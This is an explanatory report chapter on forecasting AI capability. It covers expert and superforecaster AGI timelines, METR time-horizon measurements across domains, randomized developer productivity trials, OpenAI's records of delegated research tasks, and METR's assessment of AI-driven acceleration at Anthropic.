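### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

Individual forecasters choose their own questions and often work closely together, whereas a panel puts the same questions to many people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey conducted between 20 April and 11 May of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests).

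Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. They also gave the year in which they expected this agreement, if it happened at all. To count as AGI, a commercially available system had to outperform 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labor.

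The median expert gave an 80% probability of AGI this century and, assuming it happens this century, a median year of 2050. An expert who gave both answers would put the probability of AGI by 2050 at 40% rather than 50%, because the 2050 median excludes the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century.

| Year | Probability if AGI arrives before 2100 | Approximate overall probability |
|---|---|---|
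| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The right-hand column is the middle column multiplied by 0.8, and it reaches 50% around 2057. This is only a rough guide to the panel's view, because the 80% and the dates are medians of separate answers, and there may be no expert who holds both views. A median also doesn't show how much the experts disagree. A panel split between 2030 and 2070 could have the same median as one in which everyone chose 2050.

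The panelists were also predicting a future vote, which differs slightly from predicting AGI. A panelist might expect AGI in 2045 but expect the panel to agree some years later. The Forecasting Research Institute revised an earlier report because of an error involving this kind of framing.

Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median of 2047. Both groups' forecasts look far from the AI Futures Project's 2027, partly because the definitions differ. A system could outdo all AI researchers and still fall short in some other occupation. But the project also forecasts AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, which is at least as demanding as the panel's AGI. The project gives that a 35–65% chance before 2028, while the panel's answers imply about 20% by 2039. The project and the panel therefore disagree about more than definitions, though the panel answered six months before METR's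 report on Anthropic.

The panel's shorter-range answers are easier to check. When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, superforecasters 3.5 hours and the public 3 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

The median expert expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected 2028. The waiting-time formula can be used to check whether the experts' forecasts are consistent. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 implies a doubling about every seven months, in line with the long-run trend. Reaching eight hours would take another 1.2 doublings, so a 2030 date implies a doubling time of well over two years. Experts may have expected a sharp slowdown, doubted that METR could measure horizons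 that long, or answered each question separately without working out the growth rate their answers implied.

### Scenarios, conditional forecasts and full distributions

The outputs of these exercises look alike, since each attaches a capability to a year, but they suit different purposes.

A scenario describes one possible course of events in detail and needs no probability. It is useful for finding out what a development would involve. In March 2026, METR's researchers spent two hours acting out their jobs as if they had AI systems with 200-hour horizons, according to METR's *Notes*. The exercise could reveal which parts of their work would become bottlenecks without anyone predicting when such systems would exist. *AI 2027* is also a scenario. Its title has encouraged people to treat it as a forecast of a date, but any single detailed story is less likely than the broad outcome it illustrates.

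A conditional forecast gives a result on a stated assumption. It is useful when people disagree about the assumption, or when the assumption is itself a choice. METR (2025), working with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters how much AI progress would accelerate given each of several hypothetical test results. Their answers stay useful whichever results come in. Every output of the waiting-time formula is also conditional. The forecast "a working month by mid-2027 if horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months" is defensible, but it would not be without the "if" clause. The AI Futures Project's dates are conditional as well, because they assume that development goes as fast as the technology allows. A government deciding whether to slow AI down needs that kind of forecast, but an investor who wants to know what will actually happen does not.

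A full probability distribution accounts for every possibility, including a policy slowdown, a flaw in the model and the event never happening. Decision-makers need one when they have to weigh early dates against late ones, such as when they choose how much to spend now on protection that may not be necessary for ten years. It is also the hardest kind of forecast to produce honestly, because most of its width comes from judgment. Brendan Halstead, for example, thought the AI Futures Model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and cut it to 60%. He used judgment rather than a formula, and the change probably improves the forecast.

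A forecast often needs only one probability and one date. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raises its author's estimate of the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, and describes these guesses as unstable. Readers can check at the end of 2028 whether this has happened, and the new estimate implies a chance of just over 70% that it won't have.

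## Tests in other domains and on work taken from real jobs

Most of the measurements behind these projected dates come from programming, mathematics and AI research. Time horizons could be similar in other kinds of work, so that a system with a two-hour horizon on software tasks would also have a horizon of about two hours on bookkeeping, for example. They could also be much shorter in other work but double just as often. Or the method could fail there, because a time horizon is meaningful only where tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI.

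### Nine benchmarks, from science questions to self-driving

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares nine existing benchmarks. METR relied mostly on published scores and estimated how long the tasks take people. Where it had scores for individual tasks, or for easy, medium and hard subsets, it fitted its usual logistic curve, with an allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Most leaderboards publish only one percentage per system, which isn't enough to determine both the horizon and the slope of the curve, so METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own suite, and solved for the horizon that would produce the published score.

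This shortcut works best when the horizon is close to the length of a typical task in the benchmark. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of tasks that take people 1, 4 and 16 minutes. A system that scores 50% has a horizon of 4 minutes whatever the slope. For a system that scores 95%, the horizon is about 15 hours if the slope is 0.4, 3 hours if it is 0.6 and 90 minutes if it is 0.8. METR found that the shortcut greatly overestimated the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini on LiveCodeBench, a competitive programming benchmark, because the slope there is steeper. On METR's own suite, the shortcut usually gave horizons within 25% of the originals.

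| Domain | 50% horizon of the best systems, 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics, programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2–6 months |
| Operating websites and desktop programs | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Not meaningful | Not meaningful |

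The level of the time horizon clearly did not carry over from software to computer use. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on computer use, a gap of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, that puts computer use about two years behind software. Part of the gap may have come from poor tools. The OSWorld paper, which introduced a benchmark of desktop tasks, attributes 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. But horizons were about as short on WebArena, where the AI reads the underlying structure of a web page and doesn't have to work from an image.

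If two domains have the same doubling time, a forecaster can correct a projected date by adding a fixed delay, here about two years. A fixed delay doesn't work for self-driving, because its doubling time is different too. Six doublings take two years at four months each and ten years at 20 months each, so the gap between the domains keeps growing.

METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. This supports the claim that the trend exists beyond software, but the growth rates for individual domains are rough estimates. For one mathematics benchmark, Thomas Kwa worked through sample questions to estimate how long they take. For another, METR assumed that the longest exam question takes five times as long as the shortest. The choice of domains may also bias the results toward fast growth, since benchmark tasks are easy to run and score, which makes them easy to train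 on. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks mostly don't test.

### When longer tasks are not harder

Video benchmarks show how the method can fail. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from this decline, METR calculated that success would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. Calling this a 17-hour horizon would be misleading, because a person who can skip through a video needs far less time than its full length to answer a question about it.

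Irrelevant footage might explain the weak relationship, so METR tested GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, which records how much of each video is needed for the answer. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered success by 0.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 2.1-point drop to a 0.3-point rise. METR suspects that answering a question takes about the same number of steps however long the video is. But longer software projects have more steps, and each one is another chance to fail.

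Pay was no better as a measure of difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, the success of OpenAI's o1 was not significantly related to how much a job paid. METR recommends reporting a plain percentage in such cases.

METR also left a benchmark out of its main analysis if the slope was below 0.25 for more than half the systems. A slope that low means that doubling a task's length raises the odds of failure by less than 28%. This cutoff is a practical test of whether human time predicts difficulty for AI, which is one item on Nguyen and Fithian's checklist. The answer can change as AI improves. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, human time seemed to predict success for GPT-4 Turbo but hardly at all for the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

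### Messier tasks

Domains differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference shortens a horizon. Kwa and colleagues looked for an answer within their own suite by scoring the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, features that tend to make real work harder than a test. These included whether a task was novel, whether resources were limited and whether the environment changed during the work. They then compared AI performance on messier and cleaner tasks, controlling for how long the tasks take people.

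AI systems did worse on the messier tasks than on the less messy ones, but improved at a similar pace on both. Their performance on the messier tasks showed no sign of a plateau.

A program scored every task, though, so even the messiest ones were tidier than much ordinary work. Kwa and colleagues designed these checks to detect large differences and did not rule out a meaningfully slower trend on the tasks AI would need to do to replace software engineers. METR also reports that in later research, AI performance dropped substantially when the scoring covered the work as a whole instead of relying on an algorithm.

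*Against the METR graph*, by Witkin, argues that the benchmark is not designed well enough to serve as the leading indicator it has become. The messiness results support that criticism if readers take a horizon to mean the length of ordinary job that AI can do. They give less support to the idea that the growth in horizons results from using tidy tasks.

Kwa and colleagues ran two further checks on more realistic software work. One used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems with estimates of how long each takes. The trend was again exponential, with a shorter doubling time. However, the time estimates may have been too low, especially for the easier problems, which would widen the range of estimated task lengths and make growth look faster than it was.

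The other used a small set of issues from METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who maintained the code. The AI systems' results were compatible with their measured horizons only when METR used the contractors' times. If the same ratio applied to longer tasks, a horizon of a 40-hour working week would correspond to between two and eight hours of work for someone who knew the project well. The difference is 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 8 to 15 months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. An employer who ignores this difference could expect a system to replace experienced staff about a year too early, even if the trend is exactly right.

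### Workers' ratings of everyday tasks

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested whether the relationship between task length and model success holds across the economy. They started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalog of what people do in each occupation, and used GPT-4 to pick out tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of the time. The final data cover 6,648 tasks, with up to two examples of each. Five models, drawn from a pool of 41, attempted each example.

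People with experience of the job then rated the answers from 1 to 9, based on how a manager would view them. An answer scored 7 if it was just good enough to use without edits, 8 if it matched an average worker's and 9 if it was better. Across all models and tasks, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. The raters also reported how long each task takes a person, usually one to ten hours.

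Success depended only weakly on that time. With *t* in minutes and a score of 7 or more as success, the fitted curve is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 1.02 - 0.27\,\log_{10} t$$

A success rate of 60% falls to about 53% when the task is ten times as long. With the slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length that METR found on its own suite, it would fall to about 17%.

This curve is too flat to give a useful time horizon. For the same answers from the same group of models, setting *p* to 0.5 in the equation gives a 50% horizon of about 100 hours, and setting it to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of less than three seconds. The slope is 0.08 per doubling of task length, far below METR's cutoff of 0.25, so under METR's rule these data should not be given a time horizon.

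The doubling time is just as misleading here. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the length of task at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which looks faster than the 4.3 months that METR estimated for systems released since 2023. The comparison changes once the slope is taken into account. If *b* is the slope per doubling of task length and *g* is the yearly rise in the log-odds of success on a task of fixed length, then the doubling time in years is

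$$D = \frac{b}{g}$$

A shorter doubling time can therefore come from faster improvement or from a flatter curve. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, success on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% to 70%. The log-odds rose by 0.44 over those 15 months, or 0.35 a year. Dividing 0.08 by 0.35 gives a doubling time of 0.23 years, or about 2.7 months.

| Tasks | Slope *b* | Yearly rise *g* | Doubling time | Where a 60% success rate would be a year later |
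|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's suite | 0.6 | 1.7 | 4.3 months | 89% |
| O\*NET tasks | 0.08 | 0.35 | 2.7 months | 68% |

Success on tasks of a fixed length rose several times more slowly in the workers' ratings than on METR's suite, even though the ratings had a shorter doubling time. Someone who compared only the doubling times would conclude that success rose faster in the ratings.

Mertens and colleagues call the pattern on METR's suite a "crashing wave", in which AI goes quickly from failing nearly all tasks of a given length to succeeding at nearly all of them. They call their own result a "rising tide" because newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks. A rising tide gives workers more warning but leaves fewer kinds of task unaffected by AI.

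The flat curve could partly reflect errors in the reported times, since noise on the horizontal axis makes a slope look shallower. By the usual rule of thumb, the noise would need more than six times the variance of the true times (on a logarithmic scale) to turn METR's slope into this one, which seems too much to be the whole explanation. Differences between the raters, occupations and models don't explain the flatness either, because allowing for them made the curve slightly flatter. The scoring method could also matter, because a person reading a long answer may overlook the kind of error that would make a computer program fail its tests.

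Average success also varied by type of work, from 49.8% on legal tasks to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the tests covered only tasks that involve text, such as paperwork. Longer tasks had significantly lower success rates in about half of the job families, but length made no detectable difference in the rest, so a horizon measured in one occupation may not apply to another.

Mertens and colleagues extend the recent trend to project that by 2030 models will succeed on 88–97% of these tasks at the lowest acceptable quality, and on 78–91% at better than average quality. They describe this as a fast scenario because it assumes that progress doesn't slow. The percentages apply only to text tasks that had passed the GPT-4 screen, not to all work. Even if AI can do most of a worker's tasks, the job may still depend on the rest.

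### Tasks that need judgment

The O\*NET raters could recognize a usable answer when they read it, but in research it may take months to find out whether a decision was good, which also makes good judgment hard to train. METR's tests of new models in 2026 suggest that this judgment lags behind programming. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and it solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information to prioritize.

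METR (2026) reached a similarly limited conclusion about a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it considered a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks". One of METR's main reasons was a strong result on a restricted version of a public contest in which people compete to train a small language model quickly. By specifying "verifiable tasks", METR reported a real improvement without claiming that it applied to research as a whole.

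The evaluation-design task that Kinniment and colleagues added for the November 2026 update tests judgment more directly. METR's staff found none of the AI designs useful, but Newsroom America also reports that METR calls newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Both can be true if a design can meet a minimum standard without being worth using. In that case, models have improved at designing evaluations but have not yet produced one that METR's researchers would want.

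This is evidence that models improved, but it doesn't show how fast. "Clearly below" and "borderline above" rank the models, but the distance between the labels is unknown, so they can't be used to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments in September, when it assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic (METR, 2026). Rating an argument is closer to judging a research proposal than fixing a bug is, but it is only one part of a researcher's job.

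These results matter most for forecasts of automated AI research. A doubling time of 3.6 months on checkable tasks may be a reasonable basis for predicting how soon AI can write and run experiments, but it does not show when AI will be good at deciding which experiments are worth running. If people still have to make those decisions, fully automated research could arrive much later than forecast, even if progress in programming stays on trend.

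### Keeping a test's conditions in the claim

A claim that a test result transfers to real work should include the conditions of the test. Suppose an AI system breaks into a simulated company network in every run, but the testers have switched off its safeguards and nobody is defending the network. The result would show that the system can break into such a network when its safeguards are off and nobody responds. The claim "AI can now hack any company" leaves out both conditions. To learn how well its security team would handle such an attack, a company would need a test in which defenders can detect the attack and respond.

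## Evidence from AI use at work: trials and company records

Studies of AI use at work observe people doing their own tasks, rather than testing AI under the tidy conditions of a benchmark. But workers choose when to use AI, and their choices change as it improves, so better results may come from better AI or from better choices about when to use it. A randomized trial removes this ambiguity by randomly assigning when AI is used.

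### The 2025 developer trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran such a trial at METR between February and June 2025. They recruited 16 open-source developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers chose tasks from their own to-do lists, split large ones into pieces of an hour or two, and predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mainly used the code editor Cursor Pro and Anthropic's Claude models.

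Without the random draw, developers might save AI for their hardest problems. Tasks done with AI would then take longer even if AI helped with each one.

Across 246 tasks, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%, so the data fit anything from a trivial slowdown to a serious one. The developers had expected AI to speed them up by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had sped them up by 20%.

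The slowdown is compatible with METR's benchmark results from the same period. Those results describe what AI could do alone on tasks that had been timed using people new to the project. The trial measured how long a task took someone who knew the code well, including any time spent instructing the AI and checking its work.

The developers' tools are long out of date, but their mistake about their own speed is still relevant because AI companies often ask staff how much faster AI makes them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

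### The second trial and the tasks that went missing

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. They submitted more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) published these estimates:

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
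| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero, so neither group's result rules out that AI made no difference. METR also warned that the data were only very weak evidence of how much developers' speed had improved, because the study design had stopped working properly.

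By then, many developers did not want to do half their work without AI, and some would not take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

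A trial can understate the time AI saves if developers hold back tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose a developer has 100 equally long tasks, and AI halves the time on 30 of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 15%. If the developer keeps 20 of those 30 tasks out of the trial, AI speeds up only ten of the remaining 80, and the measured saving is about 6%.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found some support for this. Developers were 6% faster with AI overall, but 12% faster on tasks where they had predicted a substantial gain. If developers were more likely to withhold those tasks than others, this lowered the measured average. The gains on the withheld tasks can't be determined from the submitted ones.

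Other problems could have biased the result in either direction. Some developers ran an AI agent on one task while they worked on another, so their recorded hours didn't measure effort on a single task. Others said the quality of their finished work differed depending on whether they used AI. One developer completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden.

*METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) reports that social media posts nevertheless presented the update as an 18% productivity boost. The posts used the estimate for ten returning developers but left out its interval and METR's warning. They also confused time saved with productivity gained, since finishing a task in 18% less time means finishing about 22% more tasks per hour.

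METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but calls this trial method "now unreliable". Researchers could instead give everyone the same fixed tasks, so that developers can't withhold any, but these would be less like the developers' own work. Or researchers could assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would reduce selection bias in the tasks, but even more people might refuse to take part, and the trial would be worse at detecting a difference.

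### OpenAI's records of delegated research

Company records don't require anyone to give up AI, but they usually have no comparison group. The most detailed are in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, which estimates how often AI agents finish tasks that the company's researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these rates for tasks finished without human intervention:

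| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied much more by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. A single horizon for "AI research" would hide that difference.

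OpenAI estimates both success and human time, using a method it described in September in an earlier report with the same main title. An AI classifier judged from each session whether the agent had succeeded, and nobody had to do the tasks by hand to time them. Epoch AI takes a similar approach to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and asks three AI models how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change.

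A constant error in these estimates would not change the growth rate, but an error that changes with the tasks would, as with METR's human times. OpenAI used an updated method for the comparison between March and October, so the rates it published in November are not directly comparable with those it published in September.

In September, OpenAI also left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose a fifth of outcomes were uncertain and agents succeeded in 46% of the others. The true success rate could then be anywhere from 37%, if all the uncertain sessions were failures, to 57%, if all were successes.

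Success rates also depend on which tasks researchers delegate, and OpenAI cautions that its figures don't isolate changes in capability. Suppose researchers delegated only monitoring and inference code, and agents consistently succeeded at 79% of the monitoring tasks and 25% of the inference code tasks. If monitoring rose from 20% of the tasks to 60%, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents. A gain of 23 points, like the one in the two-to-four-hour band, would require monitoring's share to rise by about 43 points. Changes in the mix of tasks could therefore explain much of OpenAI's trend, but only if they were large.

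The September report shows that researchers were using agents much more for monitoring, which agents do well, and this could raise the success rate. They were also delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which could lower it. Weighting success rates by March's mix of tasks would remove much of this ambiguity, as statisticians do when they adjust death rates for age before comparing countries. Researchers could still pick easier examples within each type of work.

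Other measures from these reports are easier to misread. In September, OpenAI reported that its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment adds one to the total. Fortune (2026) nevertheless described the figure as "more than three days of research output" for every human day. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that OpenAI had not shown that the extra running time produced a matching amount of research.

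By October, the figure was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Staff still complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgment. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

The Rundown AI also explains why OpenAI's 46% can't be compared with Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August. Anthropic's measure covers all of that work, weighted by human working time, and counts Claude as leading a task if it does most of the work from a broad prompt under supervision. OpenAI's figure covers only the tasks researchers chose to delegate.

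### Benchmark horizons that are 33 times longer

Google published comparable figures from its internal work in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, the technical summary that accompanies the model. Naam used both companies' records to test whether benchmark horizons carry over to real work. Naam's ratios imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes for tasks at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Converting the same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR horizons gives between six and seven hours, which is 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

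Naam also gives ratios of 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, using a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours for the strongest models available on 1 September. This calculation doesn't pair each company's results with the horizon of the model that produced them. If another developer was ahead, the ratios combine the gap between tests and work with a gap between companies, so the ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer.

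OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check. With the two time bands placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours (their midpoints on a logarithmic scale), METR's formula gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 16-minute figure is reasonably close to Naam's 12 minutes. The table also fits Naam's claim that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than benchmark forecasts predict. But success was below 50% in both time bands, so the 80% horizon is an extrapolation to much shorter tasks. The horizon barely grew because the slope of the fitted curve fell from 0.69 to 0.46.

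The log-odds of success on tasks of a fixed length rose at an annual rate of 1.8 in the shorter band and 2.2 in the longer one, compared with about 1.7 on METR's suite. If researchers' choice of tasks didn't inflate the trend, agents at OpenAI were improving on tasks of a given length at least as fast as AI systems had on METR's tests. The much slower growth of the 80% horizon is therefore weak evidence that progress is slower at work.

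The difference in level is harder to dismiss. Naam's article answers three objections: that Epoch's index may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and that some real tasks are impossible. An error in converting index scores is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Even if the conversion made the benchmark horizons four times too long, they would still be about eight times longer than OpenAI's.

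The gap is larger at 80% success than at 50%. METR's original 50% horizons were about five times as long as its 80% horizons, so a benchmark horizon of 6.6 hours at 80% corresponds to roughly 33 hours at 50%. That is about 15 times OpenAI's 50% horizon of 2.2 hours, compared with a 33-fold gap at 80%.

METR and OpenAI may also define human time differently. METR's times are for capable newcomers, and contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix issues in METR's own software. If OpenAI's times are for researchers who already know the project, a 2.2-hour task would take a newcomer 11 to 40 hours at the same ratio. That range includes the benchmark figure of 33 hours, so the difference in definition could explain the whole gap at 50% success. However, the ratio comes from a small set of issues at METR and may not hold at OpenAI.

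Impossible tasks matter most at high success rates. METR tries to remove faulty tasks from its suite, but a researcher may ask an agent to test an idea that can't work or to use data it isn't allowed to open. If a fifth of tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent can't exceed 80%. The next table shows OpenAI's October figures with different shares of impossible tasks removed. These shares are invented because the published rates don't show how many tasks were impossible.

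| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon on the rest | 80% horizon on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 15% | 3.5 hours | 34 minutes |
| 30% | 5.7 hours | 1.3 hours |

With 30% impossible, the 80% horizon becomes almost five times as long. If newcomers also needed five times as long as OpenAI's researchers, the horizon would reach about 6.5 hours, and the gap would close at 80% as well. This requires both adjustments to be large.

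Selection probably makes Naam's gap narrower than the true one. If researchers mostly delegate tasks they expect agents to manage, agents would do worse on a random sample of research tasks.

OpenAI's definition of success is stricter than METR's in one respect, because a task doesn't count if a person had to step in. In OpenAI's September report, people had intervened in more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. Counting those successes would have more than doubled the rate. The 25% success rate for complex inference coding tasks in the November figures also covers only work finished without help, so agents may have completed some of the other 75% with a little guidance. The summary of a TechRadar article on those figures (Udinmwen, 2026) describes agents as failing ("fail 75%") on all of that remainder. OpenAI's definition may be looser in another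 respect, because an AI classifier could accept work that METR's scoring programs would reject.

Naam's comparison therefore undermines the claim that benchmark horizons transfer to real work. An employer who hands six-hour jobs to an AI because it has a six-hour benchmark horizon at 80% success will see much more than one in five of them fail. It doesn't matter to that employer whether the failures come from weak AI, missing permissions or tasks that experienced staff could have done in minutes.

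The claim that a trend exists still holds, since OpenAI's own figures rose sharply in seven months. METR's growth rate also still holds as a description of its own tasks. But a projection needs a correction if its target is independent work inside a company. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a constant gap would make the target date about a year and a half later. Naam believes the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.

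### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Naam uses little data from Anthropic because the company has published less than OpenAI. METR's November assessment partly fills the gap. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

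METR drew on several estimates for its headline finding that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 | 1.3 to 3 |
| Anthropic's version of the Epoch index | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
| The same index, analyzed in other ways | Not given | 1.1 to 2.9 |
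| Models from all developers | 1.4 | Not given |

The range of 1.3 to 3 is a judgment, though Mowshowitz labels it a confidence interval, and METR would not be surprised by a figure near either end. The statistical interval of 1.5 to 2.8 depends on one way of analyzing the index. Other reasonable choices lower the estimate to 1.1, which would be almost no acceleration. METR has two possible explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would make its recent progress look too fast, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

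Outsiders can't fully reproduce even the index result, because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz notes that the estimate was about 1.7 before these models were added. With public models alone, the data would also have fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change in the rate.

AP (2026) summarized the finding as Anthropic developing AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", leaving out the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks. METR is uncertain how far its result applies to broader real-world capability. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own.

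The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than the acceleration itself. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. However, METR had no control group, and other factors probably contributed to the first acceleration in late 2025. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, notes that METR's reasons for attributing the speed-up to AI were redacted.

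Cotra also calculates how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double overall progress. Capability depends on software improvements and computing power, and AI mainly speeds up the software side. If software normally provides between half and two-thirds of progress, it has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra uses a factor of 2 to 3. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If computing power matters as much as labor, the rate of software progress grows with the square root of labor, so effective labor has to grow 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10 because new ideas get harder to find as progress speeds up.

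Anthropic's staff report a speed-up of about 12 times, which seems to confirm the calculation, although the 2025 trial showed that people can badly misjudge their own speed. The calculation also works in reverse. If AI only doubled researchers' effective labor, software would improve about 1.4 times as fast and overall progress would be 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected an overall speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anyone who finds a tenfold gain in labor implausible therefore has reason to doubt that AI is responsible for a doubling of overall progress.

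In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version had a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The small difference in wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at twice the earlier rate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

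Most of METR's key evidence is missing from the public version, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and list what it could not discuss, which included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and Anthropic's forecasts. Readers can therefore tell which conclusions depend on redacted evidence, but they can't judge whether that evidence supports them.

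There are reasons to give METR's judgment some weight. It took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models, and Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the work, and had a colleague without that conflict review the member's contribution. But METR depends on companies for access and acknowledges that it could lose future access by criticizing redactions. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion.

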